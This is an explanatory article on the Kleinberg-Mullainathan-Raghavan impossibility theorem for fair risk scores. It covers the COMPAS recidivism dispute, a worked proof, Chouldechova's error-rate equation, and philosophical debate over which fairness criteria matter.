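# Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's impossibility theorem for fair risk scores

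## The COMPAS dispute and the question it raised

A risk score estimates the probability that a person has or will have some property, such as a disease or a new arrest. Often the property is more common in one group of people than in another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that in such cases, unless prediction is perfect, no score can meet three conditions at once: a given score means the same thing in both groups, people who turn out to have the property get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out not to have it. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, credit this theorem and a parallel result by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova with starting the modern study of impossibility results in algorithmic fairness.

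The theorem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that courts across the United States use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. The company that sells it denied this, and so did three criminal justice researchers with no stake in the product. All of them used records from the same Florida county.

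### The score and the charge against it

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its vendor, Northpointe, computes the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that race is not among the questions, though some of them (whether a parent ever went to jail, how many friends take drugs) concern circumstances that may differ by race. Northpointe does not publish the formula. Tim Brennan, a co-founder of the company, told the reporters that leaving out items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate.

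The scores can matter a good deal to defendants. In 2013 a prosecutor and a defence lawyer in Wisconsin agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge, who had seen Zilly's COMPAS scores, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison.

The figures behind the charge of bias come from ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then matched these people to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a recidivist, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing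 a court date. They had the full two years of information for 7,214 people.

ProPublica then had to turn the ten-point score into a prediction that could be right or wrong. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium and high together as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. With two labels and two outcomes, every defendant falls into one of four cells.

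| Label | New arrest within two years? | Name of the cell | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | True negative | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher | No | False positive | 805 | 349 |
| Low | Yes | False negative | 532 | 461 |
| Higher | Yes | True positive | 1,369 | 505 |
| | | Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Defendants with a new arrest form the positive class, and those without one form the negative class. "Positive" means only that the predicted event happened. A group's base rate is the share of its members in the positive class. It was 51 percent for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 percent for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

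ProPublica's charge rested on two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of the negative class (defendants with no new arrest) labelled higher risk. It was 44.85 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.45 percent for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of the positive class (defendants with a new arrest) labelled low risk. It was 27.99 percent for Black defendants and 47.72 percent for white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS was therefore nearly twice as likely to label a Black defendant higher risk as a white one, and among those with a new arrest, it labelled white defendants low risk much more often. The labels were far from what Chouldechova calls error rate balance, in which both error rates are equal across groups.

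These counts include too many people with a new arrest, an error that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced to how the reporters built their dataset. Applying a proper cutoff on screening dates lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only from people without a new arrest and the second only from people with one, so the proportion of each group matters little. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, but the base rates in the table are too high.

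### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that the reporters had neglected base rates and looked at the wrong errors. In the company's view, the important measure is how often a label turns out to be correct. This is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled higher risk who belong to the positive class. In ProPublica's own table, it is 63 percent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent for white defendants (505 of 854). A label has predictive parity when this value is equal in both groups at a given cutoff, and COMPAS came fairly close.

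In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp challenged ProPublica's analysis in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They said they were not advocating for COMPAS, but worried that a faulty study would discredit risk assessment in general just when it might help to reduce imprisonment. They used ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants to compare rearrest rates within each of the three risk categories. Among those rated low risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were rearrested. The rates were 53 and 56 percent for medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent for high risk. They concluded that a given score "translates into roughly the same likelihood of recidivism" for both groups.

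This property is close to what statisticians call calibration. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a fraction v of the people given score v belong to the positive class. For example, among defendants given a score of 30 percent, 30 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants would be arrested again. COMPAS scores cannot be calibrated in this sense, because they are whole numbers from 1 to 10 rather than probabilities. But if the people with each score have the same rearrest rate in both groups, replacing the scores with those rates produces a calibrated score. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, plotted the rearrest rates at all ten scores and judged that COMPAS met this condition well, though the fit is not exact. Among people rated low, the rearrest rate was six percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white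 ones, the largest gap in the comparison by category, so a low rating slightly understated the risk for Black defendants relative to white ones.

The tables in the reply by Flores and colleagues reproduce the disparity they set out to rebut. When they counted both medium and high scores as predictions of rearrest, they found false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28 and 50 percent. They objected that one should also try counting only high scores. Doing so lowers the false positive rates to 14 and 5 percent. The gap shrinks in percentage points, but the rate for Black defendants goes from about twice the rate for white defendants to almost three times. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* made the same observation when the company brought up cutoffs.

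### One set of errors, two denominators

The two sides agreed about what had happened in Broward County but divided the same counts by different totals. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants had no new arrest. ProPublica divided these counts by the number of defendants in each racial group who had no new arrest, and found a much higher rate for Black defendants (45 percent) than for white defendants (23 percent). Northpointe divided them by the number in each group who were labelled higher risk, which gave a slightly higher rate for white defendants (41 percent) than for Black defendants (37 percent).

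Both are reasonable things to measure. A judge sees a label before anyone knows the outcome, and needs to be sure that it indicates the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Predictive values and calibration measure this. A defendant who will not reoffend is concerned instead with the chance of being treated as dangerous anyway, which is the false positive rate.

The regressions on each side differ in the same way. ProPublica predicted the score label from race, age, sex, prior record and whether the person later had a new arrest, and found Black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants who were alike in those respects. Flores and colleagues predicted the new arrest from race, age, sex and the score, and found that race added nothing statistically significant once the score was in the model. They suspected that ProPublica had mixed up its independent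 and dependent variables. But ProPublica was testing whether Black and white defendants with the same outcome get different scores, which is the error-rate question again, while Flores and colleagues were testing whether those with the same score have different outcomes, so both findings can be correct.

The two sides had one real disagreement about what the score meant. In a model of time to rearrest, ProPublica found that high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99, and concluded that the score performed differently by race. Flores and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. They noted that the difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0578) in a sample of more than 10,000 people, where even trivial differences tend to reach significance.

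ProPublica confused the two kinds of measure at least twice. Its technical response cited the likelihood ratio, the share of defendants with a new arrest who were labelled higher risk divided by the same share for defendants without one. The ratio is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the reverse, since 59 percent of white defendants labelled higher risk had a new arrest, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much the label changes the odds of a new arrest, and white defendants started with lower odds. In a later article, ProPublica wrote that white defendants labelled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with comparably low scores. The table again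 shows the reverse, with new arrests for 29 percent of white defendants labelled low risk and 35 percent of Black defendants. However, among defendants who had a new arrest, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low risk.

These measures cannot show whether the recorded outcomes are themselves fair. Every figure above concerns new arrests, and an arrest depends on the police as well as on the person arrested. Flores and colleagues write that differences in rearrest rates describe the behaviour of defendants "and the criminal justice system", and they take this as a reason not to blame the score. It is also a reason not to read the base rates as rates of offending.

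### From the dispute to a theorem

When Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, heard of the debate, he set out to find a score that would meet both sides' standards. He hoped it could falsely accuse fewer people while its labels stayed correct as often as before. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica. He, his graduate student Manish Raghavan and the Harvard economist Sendhil Mullainathan downloaded and analyzed the Broward County data. They found that they could not fix it, because the groups had different base rates and no redesign of the score would change that. They then constructed a general proof.

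Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in September 2016 and revised it that November. It appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of the eighth Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference.

Others were working on the same problem. In October 2016, Chouldechova, at Carnegie Mellon University, posted a paper with a short equation linking the two error rates to the base rate and the positive predictive value. The conflict for high and low labels follows from this equation. Chouldechova acknowledges the independent work of Kleinberg and his co-authors in a footnote, and revised the paper in February 2017. On 17 October 2016, a group based at Stanford explained the conflict to a general audience in the *Washington Post* article *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues,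 2016). A full paper on algorithms for pretrial release followed, *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017).

A paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposes equal error rates as a definition of non-discrimination. In slides for a lecture at the Collège de France, Kleinberg notes that they equalise false positives and false negatives without requiring calibration. Dropping that requirement makes the task possible. ProPublica therefore oversimplified slightly when it counted them as a fourth group and reported that all four had reached the same conclusion.

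Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the conflict between definitions of fairness to research on educational and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when psychologists proposed several mathematical definitions of a fair test. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that two of these definitions are incompatible unless the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership.

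## The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg and colleagues prove their result for a general model of risk scoring that is not specific to criminal justice. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the model is broad enough that changing the scoring method does not avoid the impossibility.

### The model

Each person has a feature vector σ, which lists the information available to the scoring procedure, such as age, earlier arrests and answers to a questionnaire. The procedure cannot distinguish between two people with the same feature vector, even if one belongs to the positive class and the other to the negative class. The fraction of people with feature vector σ who belong to the positive class is p_σ. The model assumes that p_σ is known exactly for every σ. Real procedures have to estimate these probabilities from past cases, but the assumption strengthens the impossibility result, because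 if no score can meet the conditions even with the true probabilities, better estimates will not help.

Each person also belongs to group 1 or group 2. A feature vector σ may be more common in one group than in the other, but people who share it have the same probability p_σ in both groups, so group membership adds no predictive information once σ is known.

A risk assignment sorts people into bins and gives each bin b a score v_b, meant as the probability that a person in that bin belongs to the positive class. The sorting rule depends only on a person's feature vector σ. It may send everyone with the same σ to one bin or divide them at random among several.

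The theorem applies whether or not a rule uses a person's race, sex or other group membership, because group membership can be part of the feature vector. Each σ that occurs in both groups can be split into two new vectors, σ(1) for members of group 1 and σ(2) for members of group 2. Every feature vector then identifies the group, so a rule can treat the groups differently and can account for a real difference in risk between people who are otherwise alike.

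The theorem also applies to human judges. A judge who decides from experience that a defendant is a high risk is sorting people into bins, and whatever the judge observes is part of σ. In *On Algorithms and Fairness*, Kleinberg calls the theorem "a more basic limitation on assigning estimates to equalize averages" and stresses that it does not concern computing power or powers of inference.

A yes-or-no classifier is the case with only two bins. It issues no probabilities, but the share of people with each label who are actually positive can serve as that label's score. Calibration within groups then requires this share to be the same in both groups for each label, and the balance conditions reduce to equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

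### The three conditions and the two exceptions

In this model, the three fairness conditions are as follows.

- **Calibration within groups:** for each group t and each bin b, the expected number of people from group t in the bin who belong to the positive class is v_b times the expected number of people from group t in the bin.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the average score of people in the negative class is the same in group 1 as in group 2.
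- **Balance for the positive class:** the average score of people in the positive class is the same in group 1 as in group 2.

The word "expected" is there because the rule may divide people at random.

Kleinberg illustrates the need for calibration with the example of hospitals that hire the doctors with the highest score. If women with that score are more likely to be good doctors than men with the same score, it is rational for a patient to choose a doctor partly by gender. The two balance conditions are fairly weak because they compare only average scores, so the scores can be spread quite differently in the two groups.

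Theorem 1.1 states that a risk assignment can satisfy all three conditions only if either the data allow perfect prediction (every p_σ is 0 or 1) or the two groups have equal base rates.

Both exceptions are easy to confirm. If every p_σ is 0 or 1, the procedure can score everyone in the positive class 1 and everyone else 0. If the base rates are equal, it can put everybody in a single bin and use the common base rate as the score. All positives and negatives then get the same score, which is correct for each group as a whole.

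Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical test that estimates the probability that a person carries a disease. If a larger share of women than men carry the disease and the test is imperfect, at least one of three things must be true: the estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, the average estimate for carriers differs between the sexes, or the average estimate for non-carriers does. The same holds for any imperfect test and any disease whose base rate differs between the sexes.

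### A worked example

Suppose there are only two feature vectors. The positive class includes 80 percent of the people with the first vector and 20 percent of the people with the second. The procedure gives everyone the correct probability, 0.8 or 0.2. Each group has 100 people, but the first vector is more common in group 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People scored 0.8 | 50 (40 positive, 10 negative) | 20 (16 positive, 4 negative) |
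| People scored 0.2 | 50 (10 positive, 40 negative) | 80 (16 positive, 64 negative) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.235 |

The score is calibrated within both groups, since 80 percent of the people who score 0.8 are positive (40 of 50 in group 1 and 16 of 20 in group 2), as are 20 percent of those who score 0.2 (10 of 50 and 16 of 80). But neither balance condition holds. In group 1, 40 positives score 0.8 and 10 score 0.2, for an average of 0.68. In group 2, the 32 positives are split evenly between the two scores, for an average of 0.50. The negatives average 0.32 in group 1 (16/50) and about 0.235 in group 2 (16/68).

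The procedure did not use group membership, and it made the best possible estimate for every person. The imbalance arises because most of group 2 is in the low bin. Few people in that bin are positives, but those positives make up half of all positives in group 2, compared with a fifth in group 1. People in the negative class score higher on average in the group with the higher base rate, and ProPublica found a gap in false positive rates in the same direction in Broward County.

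Raising the scores of group 2's positives would fix one of the averages, but the procedure cannot distinguish them from negatives with the same features. If it raises the scores of everyone in group 2's low bin, those scores overstate the risk and calibration fails.

### The proof

The proof begins with a single bin, with score v. Calibration requires that a fraction v of the people from one group in that bin be positives. Their total score is v times the number of people, so it equals the number of positives among them. In the example, the 50 people from group 1 with a score of 0.8 have a total score of 40, and 40 of them are positives. This equality holds in every bin, so a group's total score across all bins equals its number of positives. Dividing both by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate, r.

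Now split this average by class. Let x be the average score of the group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. Negatives make up a fraction 1 − r of the group and positives a fraction r, so

(1 − r)x + ry = r.

Group 1 in the example gives 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.5, and group 2 gives 0.68 × 0.235 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.32, up to rounding.

For each group, this is the equation of a straight line in x and y. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) has to lie on both lines. Rearranging gives

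x = (1 − y) · r/(1 − r).

The factor r/(1 − r) is the odds that a member of the group is positive, and it differs between groups whenever their base rates do. If the two groups have the same x and y but different odds, then 1 − y must be zero. The two lines therefore meet only at y = 1 and x = 0.

It remains to show that these averages imply perfect prediction. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so positives can average 1 only if they all score 1, and negatives can average 0 only if they all score 0. No bin then contains both positives and negatives. But if some p_σ lay strictly between 0 and 1, the people with that feature vector would include both, and the procedure, which cannot distinguish them, would put both in the same bin. So every p_σ is 0 or 1, which completes the proof.

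The argument assumes that each group contains both positives and negatives, since otherwise one of the averages does not exist. Smola and Smola make this assumption explicit. They also note that the original proof establishes slightly more than the theorem states, namely that when base rates differ, the data must allow perfect prediction and the score itself must be perfect.

The proof in the preprint begins with an informal sketch of a similar argument. The sketch uses counts of people instead of base rates and a single N for the size of both groups, so it works only for groups of equal size. The full proof allows different sizes. The version published in the conference proceedings omits the sketch.

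*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) draws the two lines in terms of errors. The horizontal axis is x, the average score of the negatives, and the vertical axis is 1 − y, how far the average score of the positives falls below 1. Each group's calibrated scores lie on a line with slope (1 − r)/r, which runs from the perfect score at the origin to the uninformative score that gives everyone the base rate. More accurate scores lie closer to the origin. Because the line slopes upward, the two kinds of error rise and fall together within a group.

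Suppose we try to repair the example by making the score for group 1 less accurate until its positives average 0.50, as they do in group 2. On group 1's line, y = 0.50 goes with x = 0.50, so everyone in the group gets a score of 0.5. The positives are now balanced, but the negatives average 0.50 in group 1 and 0.235 in group 2, a much wider gap than before.

The proof uses only one consequence of calibration, that each group's average score equals its base rate. The same conflict therefore arises for a score that is too high in some bins and too low in others, but correct on average in each group.

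Kleinberg and colleagues also compare their conditions with statistical parity, which requires the two groups to have the same average score. Calibration rules this out when base rates differ, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate. They add that statistical parity is inconsistent with the two balance conditions together, but this is true only if positives and negatives have different average scores. Giving everyone a score of 0.4 satisfies statistical parity and both balance conditions whatever the base rates, though it is useless for prediction.

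### When the conditions hold only approximately

No real score satisfies these conditions exactly, so the theorem would matter little if small departures were enough to escape it. Theorem 1.2 addresses this. Let ε be a relative tolerance. In each bin, the number of positives from a group may differ from their group's total score in that bin by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The average scores of the two positive classes may differ by a factor in the same range, and so may those of the two negative classes. Then at least one of two things must be true: the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε). The proof gives

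f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

The calibration condition, labelled (A′), has a sign error in both the preprint and the proceedings. The factor 1 − ε appears on both sides, which would require the number of positives in every bin to be exactly 1 − ε times the total score. The factor on the right should be 1 + ε.

As ε shrinks to zero, so does f(ε), and the theorem turns into the exact version. At the tolerances people would accept in practice, however, it guarantees little. For a tolerance of 1 percent, f(ε) is 0.105, so the base rates may differ by up to 10.5 percentage points before the theorem restricts the score at all. Beyond that, positives must average at least 0.895. For a tolerance of 5 percent, f(ε) is about 0.32. In ProPublica's table the base rates of Black and white defendants are 12 points apart, so a tolerance of 5 percent already puts Broward County under the heading of "approximately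 equal base rates", and the theorem has nothing more to say about the score. (The proof actually gives a somewhat tighter limit of √ε on the gap in base rates, or 22 points at a tolerance of 5 percent, which makes no difference here.)

The bound is loose largely because it depends on the square root of the tolerance. Reducing the permitted gap in base rates to one percentage point requires a tolerance of a hundredth of one percent. This proof therefore leaves open whether nearly fair scores exist. Smola and Smola derive a bound that is proportional to the tolerances. For a calibrated score and base rates 12 percentage points apart, it implies that if the class averages match to within 0.01, the score differs from the true outcome (1 or 0) by at most 0.083 on average, which is close to perfect prediction. If they match only to within 0.05, the limit is 0.42, hardly better than the average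 difference of about 0.5 that results from giving everyone the base rate.

### When the base rates are equal

With equal base rates, the single-bin score satisfies all three conditions, but it gives everyone the same score, so a judge or a doctor cannot use it to distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether a more informative score can also satisfy them. They measure a score's accuracy by its loss: a member of the negative class with score v adds v to the total, and a member of the positive class adds 1 − v. Among calibrated scores, the one with the lowest loss gives each feature vector its own bin, with p_σ as the score. That score often fails the balance conditions, and then any score that satisfies all three conditions has a higher loss, even though the base rates are equal.

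Sometimes the single bin is the only option, even when the base rates are equal. Suppose group 1 is the same as in the example, with a base rate of 50 percent, but group 2 now consists of 100 people who all share one feature vector with p_σ = 0.5. Because the members of group 2 have identical features, any calibrated score gives all of them 0.5. The positives in group 1 must then average 0.5 as well, and the only calibrated score with that average gives everyone in group 1 0.5.

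In other cases a better score exists. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when there are two calibrated scores, each with more than one bin, such that the positives of group 1 average at least as high as those of group 2 under one score and at most as high under the other. Choosing at random between the two scores for each person, with the right probability, makes the averages equal.

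That construction may give different scores to people with identical features, which a court or hospital might find hard to defend. If everyone with the same features must go to the same bin, deciding whether any fair score with more than one bin exists is NP-complete. This means a proposed score is easy to check, but a fast general method for deciding whether one exists would also lead to fast methods for a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

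The proof uses one of these problems, Subset Sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Kleinberg and colleagues turn any such list into a scoring problem. Group 1 has only two feature vectors, so the only way to use more than one bin for it is to give each vector its own. This fixes the average score that the positives of group 2 have to match. Group 2 has a pair of feature vectors for each number on the list, with nearly equal probabilities. Putting a pair in the same bin lowers the average score of group 2's positives by an amount proportional to that number, while any other merger lowers it far too much. The averages match if and only if the numbers for the merged pairs add up to the target, so a fast method for finding fair scores would also solve Subset Sum. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open whether the problem is equally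 hard when the procedure may split people with the same features across bins.

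## What the Broward County data show, and whether the theorem settled the dispute

Chouldechova's paper gives the most direct explanation of ProPublica's figures. Chouldechova took the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's table, whose rearrest rates were 51 and 39 percent respectively, and compared the two groups at every possible cutoff on the ten-point scale. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and came close to predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above (a cutoff of 4 labels scores of 5 and higher as high-risk). But the false positive and false negative rates differed between the groups across the range of cutoffs, including the cutoff of 7 that some critics of ProPublica preferred. A cutoff that high also misses many people who are later rearrested, and the estimates Chouldechova cites put the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive.

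### An equation for the error rates

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. The group has pN positives, and the label catches a fraction 1 − FNR of them, which makes (1 − FNR)pN true positives. It has (1 − p)N negatives, which makes FPR(1 − p)N false positives. Among people labelled high risk, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Therefore

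FPR · (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR) · pN,

and dividing by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases. For example, a label that is always right when it marks someone as high risk has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it misses half of the positives in each.

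ProPublica's counts give these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| Product (FPR) | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

The products necessarily match the false positive rates that ProPublica reported, because the equation holds for any set of four counts. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and the equation breaks that ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. Among defendants who had a new arrest, the label was applied to a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants, which contributes a factor of 1.38. The somewhat higher predictive value for Black defendants lowers the ratio by 15 percent.

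Chouldechova uses the equation to calculate the effect of lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate. If the label has a predictive value of 59 percent in both groups, the false negative rate for Black defendants must rise from 28 percent to about 70 percent, so the label would miss most of the Black defendants who are arrested again. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. ProPublica reported that she had tried a version of this on the Broward data. With errors equally frequent in both groups, the predictive value stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants, so a high-risk label would indicate a greater risk for a Black defendant than for a white one. (The equation gives 70 percent if Black defendants have exactly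 the white error rates.)

Chouldechova also calculates how unequal error rates affect punishment. If everyone labelled high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum, the average penalties of Black and white defendants with no new arrest differ by the gap in false positive rates times the range of penalties. In Broward County, that difference is 21 percent of the range. If the minimum is no jail, a Black defendant who would not be arrested again is 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a white defendant who would not be. Differences in criminal record explain only part of this. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

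### The reception in 2016 and 2017

In their *Washington Post* article, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that a risk score cannot be fair in both senses at once. They assumed that Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate within the low category and within the higher one. If Black defendants reoffend more often overall, a larger share of them must then be in the higher category, including a larger share of those who do not reoffend. The assumption is stronger than predictive parity, and it determines the direction of the gap as well as its existence. They found it hard to call a rule equitable if a score of seven meant different things for different races. But they also thought that the burden of errors on Black defendants obliged courts to look for other policies, such as electronic monitoring in place of money bail.

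ProPublica presented the research as vindication. In December 2016, under a headline calling bias in risk scores "mathematically inevitable", it described the papers as the most far-reaching critique to date of such algorithms, and reported that the formula "guarantees" more false identifications of Black defendants as future criminals. That guarantee depends on the label being equally predictive for both groups, and the same article described Chouldechova's way of using the scores without that condition. Northpointe declined to comment, and Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used COMPAS.

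In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The following January, the state's public defenders summarised ProPublica's article on the findings in a post titled *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*. They opened the post by announcing new research "to support a racial bias challenge to COMPAS".

The theorem paper supports neither side. Kleinberg and colleagues write that they do not aim to recommend how to handle conflicts between definitions of fairness, or to analyse which definitions a particular application or dataset violates. Their one general conclusion is that, outside the two exceptional cases, any assignment of risk scores can naturally be criticised as biased. The theorem also covers human judges, so it gives a defendant no reason to prefer a judge's unaided estimate to COMPAS.

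### What the theorem settled

The theorem answered the question Kleinberg began with, whether a redesigned score could meet both sides' standards, but it left much of the dispute unresolved.

The theorem does not quite fit the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. They argued about labels at a cutoff, which Chouldechova's equation covers, while the theorem compares average scores and requires those scores to be probabilities. COMPAS deciles only rank defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found reoffending rates of 22 percent at a score of one, about 60 percent at seven and 81 percent at ten. If the scores were probabilities in tenths, those rates would be 10, 70 and 100 percent. The theorem does cover the two labels as a special case, but calibration then requires the groups to have equal rearrest rates under the low-risk label as well as the high-risk one, and in Broward County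 the low-risk rates differed by six percentage points. Chouldechova's equation requires only predictive parity, meaning equal rearrest rates among people labelled high risk. The theorem better fits the defence by Flores and colleagues, who argued from the rearrest rates of people with similar scores. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, because the people above the cutoff may have mostly very high scores in one group and mostly middling scores in the other.

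Neither result determines the size of the disparity. If predictive values and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, Broward's base rates would have required a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, and another cutoff or a more accurate score would have produced a different one. With these base rates, predictive parity guaranteed only that at least one of the two error rates would differ between the groups.

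More importantly, the theorem does not establish which kind of fairness is morally required. People who accept the whole proof can still conclude that COMPAS was fair, if they think fairness requires only calibration, or that courts should not jail people on the basis of calibrated scores, if they think it requires equal error rates. Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), object that calling a statistical incompatibility an impossibility of fairness "is mistaking the map for the territory".

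### Rearrest and reoffending

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record only who was caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants counted as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the base rates and every measure calculated from them are biased. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite heavier policing of mainly Black neighbourhoods and bias in arrest decisions as reasons to suspect this.

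Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of each group reoffended, and that police caught 85 percent of the Black reoffenders and 65 percent of the white ones. The rearrest rates would be 51 and 39 percent, as in ProPublica's data, although the true base rates were equal. A score calibrated to rearrest would understate the average risk of reoffending by 9 percentage points for Black defendants and 21 for white defendants. The theorem would still apply to predictions of rearrest, but it would not rule out a score that met all three fairness conditions for reoffending.

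Nobody knows the real detection rates in Broward County, so the data cannot show how far the example is from the truth. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that if policing is biased and judges read COMPAS as a measure of reoffending, the score is miscalibrated for that use. This objection is based on calibration, the standard that COMPAS's defenders chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a partial remedy of using only data on arrests for violent crime, on the view that bias affects these arrests less.

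### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Several philosophers have argued that the conflict is harmless because one of the two standards has little to do with fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin and a place in one of two rooms, both at random. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, and the obvious method is to use the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, the results are as follows.

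| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated, but they violate both balance conditions, as well as error rate balance and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Nobody in either room has grounds to complain about the method, which uses the only relevant information and ignores which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that none of the violated criteria is necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups may be necessary, because without it the same score is different evidence about members of different groups.

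Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, whose work Hedden draws on, had traced such gaps to how risk is distributed. Room A has mostly clear cases and room B has only close ones, so the same method makes more mistakes in room B. Error rates reflect how far people are from the cutoff, while a charge of unfair treatment concerns whether everyone faces the same cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved a related result about pretrial detention. To prevent as much violent crime as possible for a given cost of detention, the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. The best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each race. It might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6, so two equally risky people could be treated differently.

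Long supports this point with the example of an essay marker. One class has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and a second class has the reverse. In both classes, 80 percent of the marker's Bs are correct. The marker gives 10 Bs in the first class, 2 of them wrong, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrong. So 10 percent of the A papers in the first class wrongly get a B (2 of 20), compared with 40 percent in the second (4 of 10). A student in the second class who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long argues that the student has no reason to wish to have been in the other class, because the same marker would have graded the same paper in the same way, and so has no complaint of unfairness between the classes.

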